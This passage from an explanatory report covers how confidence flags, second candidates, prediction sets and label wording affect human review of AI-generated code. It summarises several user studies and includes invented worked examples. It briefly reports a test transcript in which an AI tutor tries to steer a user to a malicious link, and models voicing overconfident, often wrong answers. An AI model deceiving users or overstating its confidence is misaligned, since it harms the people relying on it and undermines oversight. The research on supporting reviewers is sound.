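Participants worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was just short of significance (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. A ten-minute limit made the results less clear, because 70 per cent of participants ran out of time without highlights or with improbable tokens highlighted, compared with 44 per cent with likely edits highlighted.

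Many of the tokens highlighted as improbable were one option among several, such as the name of a new variable, rather than errors. Some participants found these highlights distracting or ignored them. In the program that converted numbers to base 7, they marked correct words such as `if` and `return`, while the likely-edit highlight marked the error, a single extra "0".

Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited also changed what people edited. Participants left 35 per cent of those tokens unchanged with the highlights and 54 per cent without them. For improbable tokens, the figures were 74 per cent with highlights and 77 per cent without, so colour alone had little effect.

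The study's figures show no sign that people neglect code without highlights. In the likely-edit version, participants left 87 per cent of unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79 per cent of all tokens when there were no highlights. But the 79 per cent includes the faulty tokens, which people change more often. Removing those using the study's reported averages gives about 87 per cent for the remaining tokens.

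Results for the base-7 program weakly suggest over-reliance. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass the supplied tests, but it still failed in one case they did not cover. About as many participants submitted this incomplete fix with the likely-edit highlight as without it. Among those who did, people with that highlight submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with improbable tokens highlighted. Only eight people submitted the incomplete fix, so the difference in time may be due to chance.

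Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed participants a design that gave the whole program a single score. Most disliked it because the score did not help them find errors, and they would still have to debug any program that scored below 100 per cent. A confidence flag on the top-ranked candidate likewise does not help reviewers find an error or spare them the debugging.

The likely-edit highlights were better than a new tool could be expected to provide, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code. The predictor built by Gros and Devanbu could highlight new code, but less accurately. The experiment also included no correct programs, so it could not show how much time false alarms waste or whether reviewers scrutinize a program less when it has no highlights.

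Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest follow-up found is *HiLDe* (2025), a code-editor extension that highlights uncertain tokens, lets the programmer compare alternatives and explains what each would change. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes another experiment with software engineers, but it measured trust and varied the explanations rather than the displayed confidence.

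### Counting the faults that slip through

How much a confidence flag helps or harms depends on how the wrong picks are distributed across confidence levels and how reviewers shift their checking in response. Suppose 20 of 100 top picks are wrong. Without a flag, reviewers catch half of them and accept the other 10.

Now the tool marks 60 of the 100 picks as "confident". Reviewers check those less carefully and catch only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. They use the time saved to check the other 40 picks more closely and catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones there. If 6 of the flagged picks are wrong, the other 14 wrong picks have no flag, and the number that slip through is

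6 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.3 = 9

That is one fewer than without the flag. If 12 of the flagged picks are wrong, the result is

12 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3 = 12

With the flag, reviewers now let two more faults through. Flagged picks are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as top picks overall.

All these numbers are invented. The least certain assumption is that reviewers take extra care with unflagged picks, so the last column of the table shows what happens if they relax on flagged picks but still catch only half of the wrong unflagged ones.

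| Wrong picks among the 60 flagged | Share of flagged picks that are correct | Faults missed if reviewers catch 70% elsewhere | Faults missed if reviewers catch 50% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 90% | 9 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 87% | 10 | 12.4 |
| 12 | 80% | 12 | 13.6 |

With closer checking elsewhere, the flag breaks even when 8 of the 60 flagged picks are wrong. More generally, it reduces the number of missed faults only if

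share of wrong picks that carry the flag < (u − n) / (u − f)

where n is the share of wrong picks that reviewers catch without any flag, f the share they catch among flagged picks, and u the share they catch among unflagged picks once the flag exists. In the example, the limit is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 40 per cent of the 20 wrong picks. This calculation counts only missed faults. The earlier threshold of 94 per cent also weighed the cost of a bad merge against the time saved, so a flag can pass one test and fail the other.

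A flag that makes reviewers relax can reduce missed faults only if they check the unflagged picks more closely. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence scores increased reliance when confidence was above 80 per cent but changed it little below that. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer care, low displayed confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer over the diagnosis. Taking longer may help, but Fregosi's participants also rejected much correct advice labelled low-confidence. In a puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped people reject an AI's wrong moves when the researchers attached the doubt to actual errors, but could do harm when the AI's own uncertainty determined where it appeared.

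Reviewers would have trouble telling which row of the table applies to them. If they catch only 20 per cent of wrong flagged picks, they will find about one error when the flag is wrong on 6 of 60 picks, and two or three when it is wrong on 12. Unless the missed errors surface later, the first flag will seem to be right 98 per cent of the time and the second 96 per cent, when the true figures are 90 and 80. To see the difference, the team would have to check some flagged picks in full, including ones that reviewers had already accepted.

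## How display order, a second candidate and a close-call notice change the choice

Even without a confidence flag, a screen can influence the reviewer's choice because it has to list one candidate first. If Candidate A is listed first, a reviewer may open it, see it pass the visible test and never look at B. To measure the effect of position alone, a researcher has to vary the order independently of the candidates' quality.

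### Choosing from a list

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiments, in which people chose which of 48 unfamiliar songs to listen to and which to download. One group saw the songs in a single column, in random order, and was not told what other people had chosen. Because the order was random, a preference for songs near the top would suggest an effect of position rather than quality.

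In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) went back to these data and gave 13 language models a similar task. Most of the models picked about equally from all 48 positions. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B modestly favoured the top, and people favoured it much more strongly. The comparison is rough because people listened to as many songs as they liked, while the models picked exactly four titles and then read the lyrics. The models' even spread of choices may also not carry over to code, where order does affect language-model judges.

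Hashemi and colleagues attribute the human preference to limited capacity, because nobody can take in 48 songs. The Music Lab participants sampled fewer than four on average. A list of four code candidates is much shorter, but a reviewer with time to read only one faces the same limit.

Other Music Lab participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another they appeared in a list with the most downloaded first. The sorted list made success more unequal and harder to predict. It was also the only display in which the first few people's choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to people who saw no counts did. The change from a grid to a list may explain part of these differences.

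The errors shrank over time. With the sorted list, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal rose from 0.58 in the first half of the experiment to 0.66 in the second, and with the grid it rose from 0.63 to 0.77.

A coding tool could create a similar loop if it learned its ranking from the candidates that reviewers accept. Reviewers would accept some code partly because it came first, and the ranker would then put similar code first more often.

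### Showing the two likeliest answers

A tool can also show a second candidate beside the first and let the reviewer choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where a model was unsure, the kind that would normally get a close-call notice. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, fact-finding, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and they treated its most frequent answer as its final one.

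From these they took the 191 questions on which the model was least confident. For each one, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants then entered their own answer, which could be either suggestion or neither. The screen did not show that the model was unsure.

The results come from 122 of these questions, each answered by three people. The researchers had used the other questions to set up their statistical models.

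| Questions | People alone | People with two suggestions | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| the 46 that GPT-5-mini answered correctly | 43.5% | 60.9% | 100% |
| the 76 that it answered incorrectly | 19.3% | 24.6% | 0% |

People gave 104 correct answers alone and 36 more with the suggestions. Twenty-four of the additional answers were on questions the model had answered correctly, so people gained mostly by adopting its right answers. The other 12 were on questions it had got wrong, and that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

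People with suggestions scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than the model, a difference of less than one question in 122. The benefit of suggestions also shrank when the three answers to each question were combined by majority vote. The majority was right on 35.2 per cent of questions without suggestions and 38.5 per cent with them.

When GPT-5-mini's own answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. They were right in 22 per cent of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Participants who rejected both were right 29 per cent of the time, but the difference could be due to chance, and they may also have known more about the subject.

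Xu and colleagues then read through the questions to see where the suggestions had helped. In some of the science questions and puzzles that people got wrong, the second suggestion was right, but people seemed to have fixated on the first. The researchers noticed this afterwards and did not test it by swapping the two suggestions. If the model put its more likely answer first, choosing it may often have been sensible.

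On 18 of the questions where neither suggestion was right, the majority of participants still answered correctly. On 15 others, the majority answered incorrectly, although the majority of people working without suggestions had been right. Eight of those 15 were factual questions that people could have looked up on the web.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A suggestion helped when it pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, or when it was nearly right and easy to correct. It did harm when checking was tedious and people used the suggestion as a shortcut. For code, this suggests that a second candidate will be most useful when the reviewer can quickly compare it with the first. Running A and B on 100 cents split among three people takes seconds, far less time than comparing two long diffs line by line.

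In another test in the study, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them, and asked people for help with any part on which its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy was 26.3 per cent, slightly lower than for people working alone.

The method failed on every deception question. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions about gardening, none of which required anyone to consider whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A review screen could have the same flaw if its only question is how the function should handle zero people, when both candidates also lose cents.

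These results are a limited guide to code review. The participants were paid online workers without expertise in the subjects, and none reviewed code. Only 46 people saw the two suggestions. The researchers recruited them separately from the 420 who worked alone, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

Always choosing correctly between the assisted person's answer and the model's would have raised accuracy considerably, to 53 per cent. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answer to choose. Across the whole collection, excluding one source on which the model was nearly perfect, using confidence to choose raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent.

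### Showing as many options as the doubt requires

A prediction set varies the number of options shown, because two are too many when the model's confidence is high and may be too few when it is low. The set contains enough options to include the right one at a stated rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to set the number.

Suppose a model labels photographs and a designer has 19 past photographs with known labels. For each one, the designer computes

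score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right label

A high score means that the model gave the right label a low probability. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest, where n is the number of past cases and α is the accepted error rate. For 19 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is the 18th lowest score.

If this score is 0.80, the screen shows every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A photograph with "bowl" at 0.70, "cup" at 0.25 and "plate" at 0.05 gets a set of two, bowl and cup. A photograph with "bowl" at 0.95 gets a set of one.

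The method works because, when the 19 old scores and the score of a new photograph of the same kind are ranked together, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of those places it is within the cut-off, so the set contains the right label 90 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although poor ones make the sets larger. But as with rescaled scores, the new cases must resemble the old ones.

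In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to one of three displays: no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a prediction set. They chose the prediction sets' error rate so that the sets and the three-label lists would contain the right answer about equally often.

| Task | Average options in the set | Right answer in the set | Right answer in the list of three |
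|---|---|---|---|
| objects photographed from odd angles | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| emotions in Reddit comments | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| types of names in sentences | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with the list of three labels on all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with sets and 55.4 per cent with the list. The sets were shorter, and their length also indicated the model's confidence. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

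Sets helped most when they contained a single label. In a follow-up on the Reddit comments, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent. Only the task with names went significantly faster with sets.

Even with help, people did worse than the model's first choice on two of the three tasks. On the Reddit comments, the model's first choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time, eight percentage points more often than people who were shown sets. These people also had good conditions for learning, because the screen showed them how often the sets contained the right answer and gave the correct label after every response.

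### When longer sets stop helping

Prediction sets did less well in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), in which 600 people labelled photographs using 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no suggestions, the model's first choice, its first ten choices, or a prediction set. The first choice and the list of ten came with probabilities, but the sets did not. Some photographs resembled those used to train the model. The researchers altered others to look different from the training photographs, by blurring them or adding artificial snow or frost.

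On familiar but difficult photographs, people were right 74 per cent of the time with sets averaging eight labels, 65 per cent with ten labels and 56 per cent with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With sets averaging about 51 labels, accuracy was only 53 per cent. On altered photographs that were still easy for the model, the order reversed. People were right 90 per cent of the time with one label, 86 per cent with ten and 80 per cent with a set.

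The table shows the altered photographs that the model found hard.

| Average size of the prediction set | No suggestions | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, sets gave the best results. In the second, they were no better than showing nothing, and the list of ten was far worse. That list contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs in this group. People who would probably have recognised many of the other eight unaided seem to have picked a wrong label from the list instead.

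When people gave a wrong answer on a familiar photograph, the right label had been on the screen 60 per cent of the time for those shown prediction sets and 80 per cent of the time for those shown the list of ten. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that comparing many labels was tiring, so people settled for one that seemed good enough.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if the effect depends on set size. Cresswell and colleagues' participants had 10 or 20 possible labels and usually saw one to three, while the longest sets in the image-labelling study had about 90. A coding tool that produces four candidates is closer to the first experiment. But a reviewer can read the word "cup" at a glance, while a code candidate may be hundreds of lines long, so even a set of three could be tiring to review.

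### What a set leaves out

Someone who has a prediction set still has to choose from it. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the best way to choose is undefined, because the set doesn't show how credible each member is. With a cut-off of 0.20, for example, two labels with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.22 produce a set of two, and so do two labels with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48. In the first case the person should normally take the more probable label, while in the second the model offers almost no guidance.

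A set of two or more candidates can therefore still have a clear favourite, which a tool would hide if it put a close-call notice on every such set. To identify close calls, the tool would need to measure the margin separately, as the rules for declaring a tie do.

The best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who looks at a patient's photograph and thinks psoriasis more likely than melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The doctor may still be right to act as if it were melanoma, because missing it would do much more harm. Calibrated probabilities would let the doctor weigh the two risks, but a set that lists both diseases leaves them out. Such a set suits someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, which is not everyone's aim.

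The stated rate is also an average over many cases, so it may not hold for the set on the screen. Suppose a tool's sets contain a correct candidate on 97.5 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones. If four tasks in five are easy, the average is 90 per cent, and a reviewer who reads "90%" on a hard task would greatly overestimate the chance that the set contains a correct candidate.

### A pool with no correct candidate

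In the image experiments, the right label was always among the options, so a large enough set would always contain it, but code candidates may all be wrong. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, showing all three candidates would have included a correct one only 84.4 per cent of the time, so no cut-off could have guaranteed 90 per cent.

A designer could generate more candidates, state a lower rate, or add a "none of these" option that counts as right whenever every candidate fails. That option would restore the guarantee in theory, but to score it, the ranker would have to estimate whether any candidate works. A ranker that only compares candidates with one another can't make that estimate.

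The missing option matters because, in the studies of suggestions, people often picked from a list that contained no right answer, even when they could have found one themselves. A reviewer who sees A beside its renamed copy could do the same.

Code also differs from image labels in that several candidates can be correct. A set meant to include at least one working candidate could contain B alone, even if C works too. The reviewer would then never learn that B and C handle the zero-people case differently. For the programmer to decide how to handle that case, the tool has to show both candidates, even though the set needs only one.

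### What a close-call notice might do

None of these experiments showed programmers a notice that two candidates were too close to call, so we can only infer its effect on code review from other tasks. The parts of the notice may have opposing effects.

A second candidate may help reviewers recognise a working version they would otherwise have missed, as the second suggestion may have done in Xu and colleagues' study. But one of the two still comes first, and some reviewers may prefer it for that reason alone. Telling reviewers that B and C are a close call could also lead them to reject both, just as the puzzle solvers in Fregosi's study rejected much good advice that was labelled low-confidence.

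A hypothetical example shows when it is worth offering the reviewer a choice. In it, 100 tasks carry a close-call notice, and the reviewer would always accept the first candidate without it. With the notice, the reviewer compares the two candidates and, when only one works, picks the working one 70 per cent of the time.

| | The ranker can't separate them | The ranker has a real lead |
|---|---|---|
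| Both candidates work | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first works | 15 | 25 |
| Only the second works | 15 | 5 |
| Neither works | 20 | 20 |
| Working code accepted without the notice | 65 | 75 |
| Working code accepted with the notice | 71 | 71 |

In the first column, the notice adds six working changes. In the second, it costs four, because the reviewer overrules a ranker that was usually right. In general, comparing the candidates helps only if

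r > s / (s + t)

where r is the share of mixed pairs in which the reviewer finds the working candidate, s is the number of tasks on which only the first works, and t is the number on which only the second does. For a true tie, the reviewer needs to do better than a coin toss. In the second column, r would have to exceed 25/30, or 83 per cent. A notice that appears too readily can therefore lower the quality of the accepted code, even if the reviewer is good at comparing candidates.

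This formula excludes the 20 tasks on which neither candidate works. A reviewer who only compares the two candidates will accept faulty code on all 20. If the reviewer also tests both against the request and finds the problem in half of these tasks, 10 faulty changes stay out of the project, more than the six gained in the first column by choosing better.

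## Wording the labels and the reason for the pick

Better wording on a close-call notice could prompt the reviewer to ask whether either candidate works, but the usual wording leaves that unclear. Suppose the screen for the bill-splitting example reads "Confident: A is best". "Confident" could refer to A's chance of being correct, its lead over B, or how consistently the judge prefers it. "Best" could mean the shortest code, the code that passes the most tests, or the code that a language model rated highest. The label also omits what the tool checked, which here is one bill that divides evenly.

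"Recommended" is no clearer, because a tool can recommend the least bad of three faulty candidates. Cursor's users had to ask on a forum which qualities its thumbs-up was based on.

### What people take "confident" to mean

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about answers marked with a confidence level. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

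How a reviewer interprets "85% confident" would affect the review. Someone who reads it as the chance that the code is right expects about one pick in seven to fail, but someone who thinks it means the tool has already verified the code may not open the diff at all.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless they know how the system calculated it.

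Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong. Depending on the group, the answer came with confidence stated in words ("high" or "low"), confidence stated as a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing added.

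Participants rated the perceived accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence marking therefore changed people's opinion about as much as actual correctness did, and neither changed it much. Participants trusted word labels slightly more than percentages, possibly because "30%" looks worse than "low".

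Differences between the types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. But trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence marking, compared with 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Participants only rated a screenshot and had nothing to accept or reject, so the study is weak evidence about what reviewers would merge.

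### Words for degrees of doubt

Small differences in wording can matter more when people have nothing else to judge by. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people questions about little-known capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on "pretty sure" 52 per cent of the time and "fairly sure" 68 per cent, though a designer might easily treat the two as synonyms. They relied on "high degree of confidence" 92 per cent of the time.

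Participants also relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about 90 per cent of the time, nearly as often as on answers that opened by expressing certainty. A top pick without a confidence flag may therefore look just as certain as one with a flag. The designer should make the tool display any reason for doubt instead of relying on the reviewer to notice a missing flag.

How people read a phrase also depends on the system's usual wording. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a follow-up with 50 people, who saw the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", from a system that otherwise sounded certain and from one that otherwise sounded doubtful. They relied on these phrases significantly less when the system usually sounded certain. On a screen that shows "very likely correct" most days, "probably correct" could look like a warning.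 If the team later changes how often the stronger label appears, reviewers may read the weaker one differently even though its wording and success rate stay the same.

*REL-A.I* cites older research finding that each person interprets phrases like "probably correct" consistently, but different people interpret them very differently. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about what the phrase means without noticing. A number avoids this problem, provided the label also explains what the number counts.

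The grammatical subject matters too. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in AI answers to medical questions. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. Nobody appears to have tested whether "The ranker isn't sure" on a label works like the first-person or the impersonal version.

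The designer also can't count on the judge to express doubt if it writes its own comment. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023. Only about 5 per cent of answers expressed any certainty or doubt unless the researchers asked for a confidence level. When asked, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47 per cent of these confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced part of this overconfidence to training on human preferences, in which raters tended to mark down answers that expressed doubt.

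Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may express doubt more readily. Even so, a tool can fill in a fixed sentence from the record of past picks and the test results, so the team controls how strong the wording is.

### Doubt about a word, a step or the whole answer

A label can cast doubt on the whole candidate or on one part of it. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail with 192 people, 48 in each group, who answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. The AI was right on four of the questions. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

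- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- the answer with its less probable words shaded red

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 61.7% |
| claims and arguments | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
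| individual words | 73.0% | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often. Agreement rose for both right answers (88.6 per cent, compared with 82.7 without shading) and wrong ones (57.3 compared with 51.7). The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. One said the tool had already summarised the key information.

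The drop in link clicks may be smaller or larger than the table suggests, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers don't match the overall rate for the diagram. The three displays also differed in ways other than level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, the scores in the other two displays came from the model's own estimates, and only the diagram gave arguments for and against the answer. The diagram may have discouraged checking because it looked like a finished analysis.

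A comment that lists each candidate's pros and cons, with a score beside every point, could have the same effect on a code reviewer. Shading unlikely tokens seems no more promising, since it didn't help the programmers in Vasconcelos's experiment.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking long AI answers that marks doubtful passages and explains why each may be wrong and what the reader could do about it. In the study, 18 people checked answers with this system and with a display of confidence cues alone. They checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload with U-Lens. The study tested the whole system, so the wording may account for only part of the improvement. For Candidate A, a label in this style would identify the line with `//`, explain that it drops the remainder, and suggest splitting 100 cents three ways as a test.

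### Reasons that persuade even when the pick is wrong

Tools often add a sentence to justify the pick. A judge that puts A first might write "A is concise, readable and passes the test", which is true but doesn't address the missing cent.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether an explanation helps people notice when an AI is wrong. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that had influenced the model. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

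Explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people had seen the AI make obvious mistakes on the book reviews and had learned to ignore it.

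They also tested a display like a close-call notice with reasons. When the AI's confidence was below its median, the screen showed arguments for the two most likely answers instead of only the first. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve. The researchers point out that someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. A reviewer who doesn't know the calling code would likewise be unable to choose between B and C after reading arguments for both.

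### Evidence the reviewer can check

An explanation may be more useful if it gives people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a fictional AI's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants submitted the AI's answer as their own.

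| The AI's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the protection against wrong answers. (People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

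Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked none of the links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not click. More careful people may click more often, which could explain the difference. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was not, so people could use them to find its mistakes.

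Test results would give reviewers independent evidence because they come from running the code, while a link to the judge's own reasoning would not. Showing the results on the screen also helps the many reviewers who would never click a link.

Visible contradictions may also help. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the consistent wrong ones. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

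A review screen can make a contradiction easy to spot by placing a claim next to a result. For example, a reviewer may accept "A divides the bill equally" on its own but recheck it when it appears beside "100 cents among 3: 33 + 33 + 33 = 99".

Experts may be harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7 per cent of the time.

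Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12 per cent more appropriate switching. However, players mostly chose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Reviewers might likewise trust a comment on a code change because it quotes the request or a line of the diff, even if its argument is unsound.

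When the players discussed their decisions, they cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8 per cent of cases, explanations in 4.4 per cent and confidence scores in 2.2 per cent. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, the share of right answers that teams abandoned rose above 10 per cent. "Two of three versions agree" would therefore be a persuasive reason to show beside a top pick, but it would also be true if those two versions were A and its renamed copy.

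Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations experimentally, so clue-citing explanations may have accompanied easier decisions.

### Label texts for the four cases

For the original label, "Confident: A is best", a tool that has compared the candidates' behaviour could substitute:

> All three versions pass the one visible test (90 cents among 3). A and B differ when the total does not divide evenly. For 100 cents among 3, A's shares add up to 99 and B's to 100.

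This text is true even though the ranker put the wrong candidate first, and it gives the reviewer enough information to reject A. If the tool hasn't tried any other inputs, the label should keep only its first sentence and add "No other input has been tried".

Nobody appears to have tested any of the label texts in this section on code reviewers. The evidence behind the wording advice varies:

| Advice | Tested or reasoned? |
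|---|---|
| Separate "it works" from "it beats the next one" | Reasoned from what the two measurements mean. |
| Explain what a number counts | Reasoned from the eight interviews by Warren and colleagues. |
| Keep one fixed phrase for each level of confidence | Reasoned from trivia experiments on how people read such phrases. |
| Express doubt in the first person | Tested on answers to medical questions, but not on short labels. |
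| Show evidence that the reviewer can check | Tested with links to sources on factual questions. Extending it to test results is reasoned. |
| Name the doubtful part and a next step | Tested with 18 people, as part of a larger system. |
| Argue for the second candidate too when confidence is low | Tested on reviews and logic questions. It lowered agreement but did not improve accuracy. |

The next table applies this advice to the four combinations of correctness and margin. The success rates in its labels are invented, and a real tool would calculate them from its own record of top picks.

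| Chance of being correct, margin | Poor text | Better text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, large (B ahead of A) | "Confident: B is best" | "B is likely to work: 291 of the last 300 picks like this one did. It also beats A, which loses a cent on 100 cents among 3." | The reviewer gets a separate basis for each claim and an input to try. |
| high, small (B and C) | "B and C are equally good" | "B is likely to work: 291 of the last 300 picks like this one did. C differs only when there are no people: B stops with an error and C returns an empty list. The request does not cover this case. Which do you want?" | "Equally good" suggests that the choice doesn't matter, when it depends on the calling code. |
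| low, large (A ahead of the version that always divides by three) | "High confidence: A is clearly ahead" | "A is better than the other version but may be wrong: 22 of the last 100 picks like this one were. Only one input has been tested. Try a total that does not divide evenly." | A wide margin over a bad candidate isn't evidence that A works. |
| low, small (A and its renamed copy) | "Too close to call: choose either" | "Neither version is likely to be right. Both return shares that add up to 99 for 100 cents among 3. Fix one or rewrite the request." | "Choose either" invites the reviewer to accept faulty code. |

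The last two labels differ in strength because a pick can fall below the 94 per cent threshold and still probably be right. A pick with a 78 per cent chance of being correct counts as "low", but the label "Neither is likely to be right" would be false for it. The tool should use that label only for candidates that have failed a check the request clearly requires, or for groups of picks that have usually failed in the past.

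The sentence "The request does not cover this case" needs a separate check, because a tie alone doesn't show that the request doesn't cover it. A model that compares the candidates' differing results with the request can overlook a requirement, so the label should show the input and both results for the reviewer to judge. In the second row, "differs only" is a stronger claim than any finite set of tests can prove. If the tool had tried 500 inputs, "In 500 inputs tried, C differed only when there were no people" would be more accurate.

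## Arranging the review so that the code gets checked

Even if a label shows the input on which Candidate A loses a cent, the reviewer can click "accept" without reading it. The designer can also change when the ranking appears, what the reviewer has to do first, and how easy it is to reject every candidate. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Medical examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring doctors to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

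### Judging before the ranking appears

In one arrangement, the reviewer looks at the candidates without seeing the ranking and records a choice. The screen then shows the ranker's top pick, and the reviewer may change their choice. Someone who has already formed a view should be more likely to notice when the ranker's pick differs from their own.

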